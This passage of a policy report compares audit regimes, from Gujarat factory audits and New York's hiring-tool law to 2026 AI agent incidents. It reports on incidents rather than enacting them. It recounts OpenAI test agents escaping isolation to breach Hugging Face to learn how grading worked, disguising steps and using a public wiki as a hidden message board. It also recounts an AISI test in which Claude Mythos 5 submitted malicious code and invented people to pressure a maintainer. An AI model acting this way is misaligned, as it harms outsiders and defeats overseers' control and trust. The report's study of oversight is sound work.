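Gujarat's rule on who needs an audit was easier to check because it depended on what a factory made, how much wastewater it produced and where the water went. The researchers used these facts to decide which factories belonged in the trial. A law on agents could likewise require an audit of any agent that has access to payments or job applications. A company could not then avoid the audit by claiming that its staff give little weight to the agent's output.

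### What the published audits contained

In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) analysed the 116 Local Law 144 audits they could find up to November 2024, which were done by 11 auditors. In 53% of the audits, at least one ratio was below 0.8, so the auditors did not give every tool a clean result.

But many of the ratios were unreliable, because 83% of the audits were missing the sex or ethnicity of some applicants. Suppose another 50 applicants in the example above did not state their sex. If all 50 were women and the tool rejected them, the women's selection rate would be 40/150, or 27%, and their ratio would fall to 0.53. If the tool selected all 50, their rate would be 90/150, or 60%, and their ratio would rise to 1.2. When Gerchick and colleagues calculated bounds of this kind, 70% of ratios could have been below 0.8. That is an extreme case, since the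 applicants with missing data are unlikely to all belong to one group. When the researchers assumed that these applicants had the same mix of groups as the others, the figure was 28%.

The law also lets auditors pool data from several employers, so an employer can publish an audit that contains little or none of its own data. In 16% of the audit reports, the auditor used test data instead of real applicants' records. Some auditors used a random number generator to produce applicants' scores. An audit based on random scores will tend to show that a tool treats groups alike, even if it doesn't.

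*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) links problems of this kind to the city's rules, which let auditors decide how to access a tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. The city standardised the calculation, but auditors may leave out some historical data, such as particular periods, if they disclose the choice.

### How the city enforced the law

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces Local Law 144, mostly by responding to complaints. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the department's first two years of enforcement. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the department had examined 32 published audits and identified one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the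 same audits. The staff also made test calls about hiring tools to the city's hotline, and 75% never reached the department.

Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the 32 companies came from lists of employers that had published audits. The department's check therefore could not have caught an employer that published nothing. It is unclear whether the department could have investigated further without a complaint. *Null Compliance* says the law gives it no power to do so, whereas the Comptroller, according to Timko and Schmidt, considered such enforcement allowed but rarely used.

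The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had limited resources. It accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It refused to study why so few people complained, or to set up a way of finding violations nobody had complained about. Timko and Schmidt's firm sells audits under this law and would gain from stricter enforcement, but DLA Piper's account agrees with theirs on the main findings.

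Factories in Gujarat had more reason to take an audit seriously than employers covered by Local Law 144. In the year before the trial, the pollution board had cut off utilities at about one factory in ten. Avin, Belfield and colleagues (2021) argue in *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI* that audits can build trust only if people trust the auditors and a failed audit has meaningful consequences. Local Law 144 sets no penalty for a bad ratio, and an employer that published no audit had little reason to expect a penalty either.

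### Large platforms and other industries

The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms to commission and pay for a yearly audit and to publish the report. Raji and colleagues criticised the proposed law for calling auditors independent even though the platforms would choose and pay them. They added that no single auditor could examine an entire platform, and that the proposal gave little guidance on what performance to expect.

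The first audit reports came out in late 2024. Such reports show which faults the auditors were willing to record, but not how many they missed. The European Commission could estimate that number by having a second team repeat a random sample of the auditors' tests, as the colleges did in Gujarat.

Older audit systems provide more evidence on how to organise the work. Raji and colleagues collected studies of several features:

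| Feature | What studies found |
|---|---|
| Choice of auditor | Car owners tended not to return to emissions-testing stations that failed their cars |
| Sale of other services | Stations with more services to sell were more likely to pass cars that broke the standard |
| Familiarity | In nearly 17,000 audits of suppliers, inspectors were more lenient at sites they had inspected before |
| Access | Factory audits by the accounting firm PwC omitted major violations, partly because managers screened the information and interviews |
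| Training | Food inspectors who saw the same conditions disagreed 60% of the time on how to apply the health code; training and peer review improved their consistency |
| Checks on auditors | Financial auditors did better work if a US oversight board could inspect it |
| Publication | Publishing food inspection results improved compliance in one study but had little effect in others |

The findings in the first two rows agree with the Gujarat trial, although a car owner's choice of testing station is a much smaller transaction than a developer's choice of auditor. The evidence on familiarity is harder to apply, because a new auditor may be less lenient but also knows less about the company, and studies of compulsory rotation gave mixed results. Gujarat already limited auditors to three years with the same company when they falsely passed 29% of readings, so rotation is a weak safeguard on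 its own.

Raji and colleagues consider poor access the most serious weakness of AI audits. A voluntary audit of HireVue, which sells software for assessing job applicants, covered the company's documents on a single assessment and included no independent test of its data or models. Raji and colleagues recommend an oversight board, a register of audit results, and either having a regulator or accreditation body choose the auditor or having a central fund pay for the audit. They acknowledge that their evidence is selective and that one feature of an audit system may work only in combination with another. Better access, for example, may achieve little if the auditor fears losing the client.

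### From factories to AI agents

A regulator could adapt the Gujarat reform to shopping agents like Ana's by charging a levy on the companies that offer them, assigning each company an auditor at random, and having a second team repeat one in five of the auditor's test orders. Software auditors have the same reason to please a paying client as factory auditors, so these changes would probably make their reports more honest. The improvement could be much smaller than in Gujarat, because auditing there was so poor to begin with.

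Re-checks would be harder for agents than for factories because agents change faster. A boiler is much the same ten days after an audit, but an agent may have a new model or tool by then. If the second team got a different result, it could not tell whether the auditor had been careless or the agent had changed. When Gerchick and colleagues compared New York's audits from 2023 and 2024, they could not tell whether a tool had changed in between because they had no version numbers. A regulator could require a version number in every report and have the company keep that version available for re-checks, though the shops' websites would still change in the meantime.

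Chance also matters more with agents that make occasional mistakes. Suppose an agent gets 2% of orders wrong and an auditor places 100 test orders. The auditor will see no mistakes about 13% of the time and four or more about 14% of the time. Two honest teams could therefore report different results, and a reward for matching the re-check would depend largely on luck. The regulator would need to use larger samples or average an auditor's accuracy over many audits.

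Auditors in Gujarat also arranged their visits in advance, so a factory could run its pollution controls only on the day of the visit. An AI company could similarly give its auditor a more cautious agent than its customers get. The auditor could avoid this by opening ordinary customer accounts and placing orders without warning.

The criteria for judging agents are less settled than a limit on smoke. If Ana's agent buys a filter that fits but comes from an unfamiliar brand, one auditor might count the order as correct and another as a mistake. Avin and colleagues noted in 2021 that AI often lacked technical standards, so experts had to judge each system where it was in use. A regulator could write rules for common cases and train auditors to apply them consistently, since food inspectors disagreed with each other even when they had a written code. It would also have to specify which tasks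 the auditor tests. Otherwise a company could meet a precise standard with convenient data, as New York's rules allow.

Finally, random assignment requires enough auditors. In Gujarat, more firms wanted to join the trial than it needed, and the colleges that did the re-checks never competed for the same audits. In New York, three firms produced more than half of the audit reports that Gerchick and colleagues collected. Firms able to test the most advanced models may be scarcer still. If only three firms can do the work and one is excluded because it sells consulting to the developer, one of the remaining two must do the audit and the other must re-check it. They might swap places at the next audit, which gives each a reason to go easy on the other.

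Raji and colleagues propose widening the pool of auditors by accrediting public interest groups, law firms and journalists. That would help sooner with shopping agents than with frontier models, since a consumer group can test a shopping agent with a few customer accounts and a budget for returns.

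## Cases in which outsiders checked a company's account of its agents

In Gujarat, a second team repeated the auditors' measurements and showed how many were false. Nobody does this regularly for AI developers. But in 2026, outsiders checked several companies' accounts of what their agents had done, and some found things the companies had missed or left out.

In the best-documented case, in July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI wanted to measure how well two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model it never meant to release, could find and exploit software flaws. It had switched off the safeguards that customers' versions have, and relied on keeping the agents off the internet and apart from each other.

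### From the first signs to disclosure

Most of these dates come from OpenAI's technical report of 26 August. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* adds that Hugging Face reported the break-in to law enforcement.

| Date in 2026 | What happened, and who knew |
|---|---|
| 12–13 May | Agents in training start leaving each other notes on an internal file service. One uses a Hugging Face user's exposed credentials to look for a missing file. OpenAI's report mentions nobody who noticed at the time |
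| About 26 May | Agents reach the internet without permission. A team inside OpenAI sees some of this, and some of the notes |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to odd network traffic. Staff trace it to a test and advise that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | The file service has failed under the agents' activity. Staff find signs of a break-in and take the service offline |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cybersecurity tests |
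| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face, which contains the attack without knowing whose agents they are |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether the attack affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 July | Another alert at OpenAI. Staff see no link to Hugging Face |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacts the company. The two compare records and find a match |
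| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible |

OpenAI's staff were warned three times before the break-in. The alerts of 27 June and 5 July worked, but the people who received them underestimated the problem. According to OpenAI, the leaders of the July response did not know that the agents had a message board or why it mattered. The company concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led it to act sooner.

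OpenAI and Hugging Face each had only part of the record, as with Ana's filters, and they found the link to Hugging Face by comparing what they had. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel credentials OpenAI had found, and learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled them because the attacker had used them.

### Two reports on the same day

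OpenAI invited METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, to study the agents' behaviour with Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Their report came out on 26 August alongside OpenAI's own. Theirs was 91 pages long and OpenAI's was 37, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026).

About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI describes the attack as an attempt to find or steal the answers to the test. But METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that the agents could already produce the answers, and attacked mainly to learn how the automatic marking worked so that they could make their answers look honestly earned. The difference affects prevention, because hiding the answers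 better would not by itself remove the motive METR describes.

The reports also differ on how many of the test's tasks were impossible. OpenAI and METR both regard impossible tasks as a cause of the cheating. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks (22%) were never solved by any model. METR cites the test creators' estimate that 30–40% of the target programs cannot be exploited in the intended way. If that estimate is right, some of the answers OpenAI counts as correct may have come from cheating.

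Forlini noticed that OpenAI had not published the instructions it gave the agents. METR partly filled this gap by reporting that OpenAI had clearly told the agents which single method was allowed and warned them that any other would fail. The agents' reasoning showed that they knew this, so unclear wording is not a good excuse for what they did.

METR also found that about 7% of the transcripts it examined (roughly 90) contained steps the agents had disguised. All the examples it found were small experiments and easy to spot. OpenAI wrote that none of the attempts it observed had affected the logs its graders and monitors use. Both statements can be true if the monitors use a different log from the one METR read, but METR could not rule out that some agents had altered records without leaving a trace.

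### What METR could not check

METR did not audit OpenAI's report. Its researchers did not see that report before publication, and confirming its claims was outside their remit. Their remit also excluded the earlier incidents in training, the later break-in to OpenAI's own systems, and the company's investigation and planned remedies. OpenAI set the review period, 26 June to 13 July. It could also redact any non-public information, although METR was free to describe the scope and terms of its work. METR states that, except where noted in METR's report, OpenAI removed nothing important to its conclusions.

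Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. OpenAI first gave them about 285 transcripts that its staff had selected. The researchers pointed out that this set was incomplete, and OpenAI supplied a larger one, bringing the total to about 1,300. METR estimates that these covered slightly more than 90% of the agents' activity on the main message board. Without the larger set, OpenAI's selection would have shaped the findings much more.

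No person could read that much text in six days, so the researchers relied for most of the analysis on AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. METR found errors in these agents' work and noticed that they tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were reading about. It saw no deliberate deception but wasn't confident it would have detected any. A second analysis with another company's model would have been a useful check, though OpenAI might have refused to send it the transcripts.

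METR took no payment but used about $400,000 of free computing credit from OpenAI. It acknowledges that its work also depends on good relations with developers, and that it worried a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators. These concerns influenced some decisions about drafting and redaction, although METR stands by its conclusions. An auditor that charges no fee can therefore still have a reason to please the company, because the company decides whether to give it access again.

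Nobody outside OpenAI has confirmed the report's claim that the monitoring OpenAI has since introduced would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. In a separate exercise listed among METR's publications, a METR employee and a Redwood employee spent three weeks testing OpenAI's internal monitoring and found several new weaknesses. OpenAI's claim could still be right, since a monitor with weaknesses can catch agents that have no information about them.

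### Discoveries in September

Other researchers worked without OpenAI's permission, using traces on the public internet. The Nightingale Collective, an independent AI safety group, found that OpenAI's agents had been using a dormant German programming wiki as a message board (Fortune, 2026). In Willison's timeline, the agents started posting lists of links on 24 May and a human moderator cleaned up the pages on 2 June, almost seven weeks before OpenAI connected its agents to Hugging Face. The moderator saw spam and probably could not tell whose it was. An identifier attached to each agent could have shown whom to contact, though an agent evading its developer's controls may not keep one.

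The group then identified at least 12 more affected websites, according to *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (Nolan, 2026). Another case involved RubyGems, a public library of software packages. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that OpenAI's employees only realised their agents were responsible after the Nightingale Collective found the activity.

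Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses* (2026), a reprint of a Reuters article, reports that Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, an independent researcher in Germany, found evidence that OpenAI's agents had compromised two Hugging Face accounts and used them to send oddly formatted files to Hugging Face's servers as early as 13 May. He and other researchers thought the agents were looking for a way in. They found no evidence that the agents succeeded, or that this activity was part of the July attack. Two outside experts, one from the security company SentinelOne and one from the Nightingale Collective, agreed that the activity matched the known behaviour of OpenAI's agents.

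OpenAI replied that it had already disclosed the event of 13 May, which is partly true. Its August report describes one agent using one exposed credential that day to search for a file, but does not mention a second account or any probing of the servers. The report's list of key events also gives 26 May as the date of the earliest confirmed file that agents wrote to an outside platform. If Wiedermann-Moeller is right, agents were sending files to Hugging Face 13 days earlier, though he and OpenAI may be counting different kinds of file. METR could not have settled this, because its review period began in late June.

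Wiedermann-Moeller believes that OpenAI could have prevented the July attack if it had caught the probing in May. Earlier detection would have given the company another chance, but it already had three warnings and kept testing or soon resumed. It might have done the same after a fourth, unless that warning reached someone with the authority and willingness to stop the work. OpenAI has since promised a clearer procedure in which staff should pause an activity if they cannot dismiss a serious alert as false within 30 minutes.

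In Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026), Thomas Larsen, a co-author of one of the outside reports, says he wants OpenAI to report such incidents much faster and in more detail. A company might wait because an early report may be wrong and details of an unrepaired flaw can help attackers, but neither reason prevents it from privately telling the owner of an affected website.

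### The official response

Public authorities mostly reacted to what others had found. Hugging Face went to law enforcement before anyone knew that OpenAI was involved. Fortune reports that a US member of Congress promised hearings if the Democrats won the House in November, which they did. New York State Assembly member Alex Bores asked whether OpenAI had answered the EU's questions while stonewalling Congress, and whether that showed the need for compulsory rules. METR's president, Chris Painter, gave written testimony to the Senate on 30 September. The UK Information Commissioner's Office made the enquiries described earlier.

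California's law may not have required OpenAI to report the break-in, because it injured nobody. This leaves a gap for incidents that are serious but not catastrophic. A duty to notify the affected company and one public authority would have covered the incidents at Hugging Face, the wiki and RubyGems, but only if OpenAI knew about them.

### When the overseer ran the test

In late July, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found that agents in its own test had acted against real people and organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 attempts by seven models at a cybersecurity challenge. AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cybersecurity safeguards to measure the models' full abilities.

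AISI counted 19 actions that went beyond the test, in 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took two in a single run. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and invented people to pressure the project's maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but acknowledged that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

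By these figures, about 21% of the Mythos 5 runs (9 of 43) included such an action, compared with about 3% of the GPT-5.6 Sol runs (1 of 35). These rates are a poor guide to how often either model would misbehave elsewhere, because the runs were not independent. One agent was responsible for much of the activity, and later agents found and used material it had left online.

The behaviour began on 25 July. On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test machine and stopped every run within an hour. The maintainer had challenged the code while the agent was still active, so probably before AISI's team noticed the data. AISI then worked with GitHub, the site that hosts the project, to remove what the agent had left and inform the users it had contacted. AISI published its report on 4 August.

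AISI attributed the behaviour to the way it ran the test as well as to the model. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to treat the challenge as unsolvable within the rules. AISI had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, and nobody was watching the test live. But AISI also found the behaviour in runs where the agent had everything it needed, so these mistakes do not fully explain it.

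Anthropic's account agrees with AISI's on the main facts. In its first statement, quoted in Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), the company called for a broader discussion of how to test capable agents safely. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, describes "unauthorized actions on the live internet" and notes that the model had deliberately been given internet access. The company's tone was harsher by October, when *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". AISI's first report had written of "potentially deceptive" behaviour. Anthropic's judgment deserves some weight because a company has little reason to exaggerate its own model's faults.

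AISI's first report left open whether Mythos 5 understood that its targets were real. The institute's October follow-up, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, replayed the scenario and found that telling the model its target was a real, unrelated person did not reduce how often it attacked. When researchers asked it separately, the model often said such an attack would be harmful. This weakens the explanation that the model thought it was playing a game, although a model in a replay may not believe what researchers tell it. Newer Claude models attacked less often but more often said they were being tested, so some of the improvement may come from recognising the test.

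AISI designed the test, failed to watch it closely and then investigated the result, so it had its own reasons to present the case favourably. It still published its mistakes and planned a review by METR. It also searched about 40,000 transcripts of past tests for similar behaviour, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. A developer would have to do a comparable search to show that an incident was isolated.

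### Does the record understate the risk?

In October 2026, METR proposed a method for assessing unreleased models. The assessor first surveys the record of how such models have misbehaved, then asks whether that record understates the risk. Unreleased models matter because a company can use them for months before releasing them, and may never release them. About 95% of the agents in the Hugging Face attack ran on a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release, so an audit at release would never have examined it. METR (2026) had argued in June for assessing a whole company at regular intervals, instead of one model at its launch.

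The record is a sensible starting point because it contains things agents have done. The Decoder reported that METR had documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, left a test environment or faked results. But a short record can mean either that agents rarely misbehave or that few people are looking. Before the attack, OpenAI monitored its models' written reasoning mainly when employees used them for coding, and much less in the research work where this incident began. Agents may also hide evidence, as those in the disguised transcripts tried to do.

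One way to estimate what is missing is a method that biologists use to count fish. Suppose that a company's own log lists 20 incidents. An outside team searches independently and finds ten, of which four are in the log. The company has then recorded about 40% of what the outsiders could find. If it also recorded 40% of everything else, the total is

20 × 10 / 4 = 50 incidents,

and the log misses 30 of them. The estimate is too low if some incidents are hard for both teams to find, which is likely when agents conceal their actions. It also works only if the company hands over its log before the outsiders publish, because otherwise it can add their discoveries and claim to have known.

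Nobody can yet make this calculation for OpenAI, because the company has not published a complete list of what it knew and when. The September discoveries show that a developer can publish a long and apparently frank report and still miss or omit relevant events, but they do not show how often this happens. Researchers looked hard at OpenAI because of the attack, and they could find only activity that left traces on public websites, so they would have missed an agent that misbehaved entirely inside a company's network. They also cannot calculate a rate from the 44 cases, because nobody knows how many agent runs were harmless.

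These cases are even weaker evidence about agents like Ana's. They mostly involved tests or training without the usual safeguards, and OpenAI's early experiments suggest that its normal safeguards reduce such break-ins more than a hundredfold. However, if an agent like Ana's placed a wrong order for filters, there would be no trace on a public website for a volunteer to find.

### METR's assessments of Anthropic

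Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a trial of company-wide assessment in February and March 2026. Each company gave the assessors access to its most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. In October METR also published a review of the section of Anthropic's August risk report on misalignment (a model's pursuit of aims its developer did not intend) in high-stakes settings.

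In its next assessment, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (published on 5 November), METR used internal data to estimate that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025. METR judged that most of the increase probably came from AI helping with the research. It also concluded that the company's August risk report had understated the acceleration.

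Assessments go out of date sooner when models improve faster. If models improve twice as fast, a yearly audit has to cover twice as much change, and a company has half as long to repair a weakness before a more capable model can exploit it.

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI-accelerated progress, which applies whether the company observes or expects the acceleration. Five days after METR's assessment, Anthropic announced in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". The company and METR therefore agreed that progress was speeding up but gave different accounts of how much it had already sped up.

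Readers cannot easily judge who is right, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Its stated reason, which is plausible, was that describing what speeds up research could help other developers move faster. The public therefore has to trust METR's reading of data that only METR and Anthropic have seen. A second assessor with the same access could check METR's work, as in Gujarat, without anyone publishing the data.

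### How much access is enough?

METR's terms varied considerably from one assessment to the next:

| Assessment | Access | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Four developers, early 2026 | Most capable internal models, with raw reasoning | A one-month window |
| OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face | About 1,300 transcripts with raw reasoning; conversations with nine researchers | Six days on site; dates set by OpenAI; OpenAI could redact |
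| Anthropic's own incidents of July 2026 | Transcripts from outside the period of the incidents; staff free to share confidential information | Eight weeks, unless both sides extend it |
| Anthropic's pace of research | Internal data | Readers cannot see most of the key evidence |

The third row covers incidents in which Claude models reached real computer systems during tests that should have been offline. Anthropic's agreement would have suited the OpenAI case better than the terms METR had there, because it allowed investigators to look beyond the known dates, where they might find earlier signs.

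For serious incidents, METR wants independent researchers to lead or review the investigation. METR also wants them to be able to run the models involved and analyse the training data, according to The Decoder. A transcript records what an agent did once, but investigators can test why it did so by running the model again with one condition changed, as AISI did. Training data may show where a habit came from. OpenAI reported that its research model had earned rewards in training for cheating and for probing its surroundings, but this was outside METR's remit, so the public has only the company's account.

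Containing a dangerous model can conflict with studying it. The Decoder reported that after the attack, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the research model and cut off research access to it. These steps made another incident less likely but further experiments harder. A company could keep a sealed copy for investigators to run on isolated machines, though the July attack showed that isolation can fail.

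Developers also have reasons to limit what investigators publish. Transcripts may contain usable attack methods, and a model's raw reasoning can help competitors train their own models. METR's private report contained more than 100 excerpts of raw reasoning, and OpenAI allowed METR to publish 30. Limiting publication does less damage than limiting access, because investigators who have seen everything can still say whether the unpublished parts would change their conclusions.

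All of this access was voluntary. *METR Investigates OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident and California Legislature Advances IVO Framework*, from the think tank CSIS, discusses the METR investigation together with California's bill on verification organisations. Neither the law that California eventually passed nor the Illinois audit law would give an investigator like METR an explicit right to run a model.

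A stronger precedent is the US National Transportation Safety Board, which can demand evidence after a plane crash and publish its findings without the airline's consent. An investigator with similar powers would not have to worry about being invited back after a critical report. However, companies might cooperate less willingly, and METR got its second and third sets of visits to OpenAI because the company chose to invite it back. A public investigator would also need people who can make sense of more than a thousand very long transcripts, and it would compete with the companies it investigates to hire them.

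## What platform operators see and control in deployed agents

METR depended on OpenAI for transcripts because the company that runs an agent holds most of the record of what the agent did. For an agent in everyday use, that company is usually the platform operator. The operator can give the agent an identifier, keep logs, monitor the agent live, limit its permissions and shut it down.

Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Visibility into AI Agents*, examined the first three of these tools. By "visibility" they mean information about where, why, how and by whom agents are used. Each of the operator's tools could have missed something about the agent that bought the wrong filters for Ana's water jug:

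| Tool | What the operator learns or can do | What it could miss in Ana's case |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | Show outsiders which agent is acting, and for whom | Whether Ana wanted these filters |
| Activity log | Reconstruct the agent's steps afterwards | What Ana meant by "my new jug" |
| Live monitoring | Catch a breach of a clear rule as it happens | An order that breaks no rule |
| Permission limits | Block whole types of action, or large payments | A bad choice within the limits |
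| Shutdown | Stop further actions | An order the shop has already accepted |

### Identifiers and logs

An identifier can point to a particular agent or show only that an agent is involved. Chan and colleagues suggest linking the identifier to an "agent card" that lists the underlying model, the agent's tools and permissions, and the people and companies responsible for it. If people reported an agent for running a financial scam, a regulator could look up its card and ask the operator to investigate the agent or shut it down.

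Companies have since built parts of this. ChatGPT Agent signs every request it sends to a website, and the site can check the signature against a key OpenAI publishes. Staufer and colleagues found that no other product among the 30 they studied did this at the end of 2025. Seven published stable names and network addresses that a site could use to recognise them. Six presented themselves as something like an ordinary Chrome browser on a home or local connection. Microsoft's Entra Agent ID, as Kroehl describes it, handles agents' identities within a single company, so it would not help an outside shop.

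Twenty-one of the 30 products had no documented practice of disclosing by default that they were AI. That may have changed since August 2026, when the EU's disclosure duty took effect.

Kolt (2025) points out in *Governing AI Agents* that developers can design an agent to record its own activity automatically, which in some ways makes its actions easier to follow than a human assistant's. Deciding how much to record and how long to keep the records is harder. A hiring agent's bias may become visible only after hundreds of decisions, so Chan and colleagues argue that some logs may have to outlast the agent that produced them. They also warn that an agent can start other agents to do part of its work, and that there was no reliable way to detect this when they wrote. An operator's log could therefore miss the work those other agents do.

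Users' access to these records varies widely. Ten of the products in the Index showed a detailed trace of the agent's actions and reasoning, and six showed a summary of the reasoning. Twelve either gave users no way to monitor usage or only warned them when they reached a limit. The operators may keep fuller logs than they show their customers.

### Live monitoring, permissions and shutdown

An operator can monitor an agent live without storing anything, much as a messaging service can delete a harmful message without keeping a copy of the chat. This matters for business customers that do not let operators keep their data. Live monitoring requires immediate decisions, so Chan and colleagues think it works best for clear rules, such as spending caps and bans on certain tools. The monitor can also pause a suspicious action until the user confirms it, as banks do with unusual payments.

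An operator that runs many agents can also look for patterns across them. For example, a hundred agents raising the same price together may be colluding, even if each increase is unremarkable on its own. No single user or shop would have the data to notice this.

Anthropic has built a live monitor into Claude Code, its coding agent. By default, Claude Code asks for approval before every file change and command, and some developers respond by turning the checks off. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* describes an option between these two, in which a classifier reviews each action before it runs and looks for destructive ones such as mass deletions. Willison noted in August 2026 that auto mode would have failed to prevent the action in 11% of cases. But he prefers it to constant approval requests, because people who must click "OK" every few steps stop reading what they approve.

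Permission limits can be much more detailed than Ana's $50 rule. Kroehl describes a machine-readable authorisation that lets a shopping agent place orders but keeps it out of the shop's administration pages. It also caps the value of each transaction, allows 20 actions an hour between 8 a.m. and 8 p.m., and expires after three months. In Kroehl's system, though, a refusal is only a signed record, and the company relying on it decides whether to block the action, so these limits protect Ana only if someone in the chain enforces them.

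Some agent products lack precise shutdown controls. Staufer and colleagues found four products that could act autonomously but had no documented way to stop them. On some business platforms, the only options were to stop every agent or withdraw the whole deployment. A company using such a platform might leave a faulty agent running because stopping it would also stop the agents that answer its customers.

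### How closely users supervise agents

An operator's records also show how people supervise agents. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions from late 2025 and early 2026. These included 998,481 randomly chosen tool calls (single actions such as running a command or sending a message) by agents that customers had built on Anthropic's models. Anthropic could follow whole sessions only in Claude Code, where it is both the developer and the platform operator.

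People gave Claude Code more freedom as they gained experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns (a turn runs from when the agent starts working until it stops), compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions.

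Anthropic concludes that people move from approving each step to watching the agent and intervening when necessary. This is plausible, but the figures may have other explanations. Experienced users may set harder tasks, which need more correction. People who distrusted the agent may have stopped using it long before their 750th session, leaving the more trusting users in the data. Manual approval is also the default, so some newcomers may not have changed the setting yet.

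The figures also don't show whether users stepped in at the right moments. Resilient Cyber's newsletter article *the human in the loop illusion* cites a 93% approval rate as the headline number on how people handle agents' permission requests. If 93% of the requests were harmless, a perfect reviewer would approve 93% of them, but a careless reviewer could reach the same rate while rejecting the wrong requests. An operator could tell the two reviewers apart by checking a sample of approved and rejected actions for mistakes.

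The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. Over about three months, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeded rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes. Claude Code also stopped to ask questions more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. A question such as "Which jug do you mean?" would have prevented Ana's wrong order without her having to watch the agent.

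In agents that customers had built, Anthropic found signs of human involvement in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks but 67% on the most complex. It judged 0.8% of all the calls, about 8,000 in the sample, to be irreversible. Claude classified the calls and sometimes detected a human where there was none, so the real level of involvement is probably lower.

Anthropic says that, as a model developer, it could not tell whether a financial trade was real or part of a test, or whether a person checked the agent's work afterwards. It also has no reliable way to link separate requests from a customer's agent into one session. The developer of the model behind Ana's agent might therefore see a request to buy filters but be unable to connect it to the earlier search of her order history. The platform operator could make that connection because it runs the whole session.

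These findings may not apply to shopping, because nearly half of the tool calls were for software engineering, where a programmer can often find a mistake by running the code. Ana had to wait for a parcel to arrive before she could find one.

### What operators disclose about safety

Outsiders learn much less than operators do. Staufer and colleagues looked for eight kinds of information about safety, testing and social impact for each of the 30 products in the Index, and found nothing public for 135 of the 240 entries. Information was missing most often for business platforms (66% of entries) and browser agents (60%), and less often for chat products (44%). Claude Code was the only product with public information in all eight categories, while Moonshot AI's and Manus's products had it in only one.

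Twenty-five products had no published internal safety test results. Nine had published scores on tests of ability, often without comparable information about safety. Eighteen had a programme for outsiders to report security flaws, which helps with break-ins but less with mistakes such as an agent ordering the wrong goods.

Some companies may have unpublished tests, but Staufer and colleagues gave every company four weeks to correct its entry, and only four companies sent substantive comments. A company with good results could easily have publicised them then.

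Business platforms also tend to leave safety to their customers. Several offer optional safeguards but disclose little about built-in ones. A platform operator can then cite the safeguards it offers, while a deployer may assume they are already on. A regulator could remove this ambiguity by requiring platforms to publish which safeguards are on by default.

### Regulating the interface

A regulator could also specify what users must be able to see and do on screen. *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* (Feng, Kim and colleagues, 2025) proposes this after examining 22 systems. Governments already regulate interfaces in other fields. The US, the UK, the EU and Canada, for example, require marketing emails to contain an unsubscribe button.

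The proposal covers six features:

| Feature | What the user could do | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Visible thoughts, plans and actions | Follow the agent step by step | The displayed reasoning may not be what produced the action |
| Transfer of control | Interrupt the agent or take over | The agent may stop halfway through an action |
| Watch mode | Supervise directly on sensitive sites, while the agent captures less data | The user may look at the screen without paying attention |
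| User-written rules | Set conditions and decide when the agent must ask | A rule may be ambiguous, or may switch off a safeguard |
| Editable memory | See, correct and delete what the agent has stored | The operator may hide the option deep in a menu |
| Visible sandbox | See that the agent is confined, and whether the confinement is holding | A poor indicator may give false reassurance |

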